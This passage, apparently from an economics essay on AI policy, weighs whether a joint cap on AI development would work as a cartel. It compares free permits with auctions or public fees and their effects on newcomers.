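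The cartel charge is more convincing for some designs than for others. Racing costs money, so a joint hard cap could raise the leaders' profits by letting all of them spend less. But in the example, both companies get 2 when they race and nothing when they stop, so they would have no financial reason to want a joint cap. They would have one if racing left each of them at −3. The losses that OpenAI and xAI have reported make that case plausible, but companies often lose money for years while building a business they expect to be profitable later.

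It also matters who receives the money. A public fee or an auction gives the profit from scarcity to the government, whereas a cartel keeps it. Free permits are closer to the cartel that critics fear. If established developers received 100 free permits and the market price were $10 million each, their permits would be worth $1 billion, and a newcomer would have to buy permits from its competitors before it could start. In an auction, newcomers and established developers would pay the same price, although the companies with the most cash could still buy the most permits.
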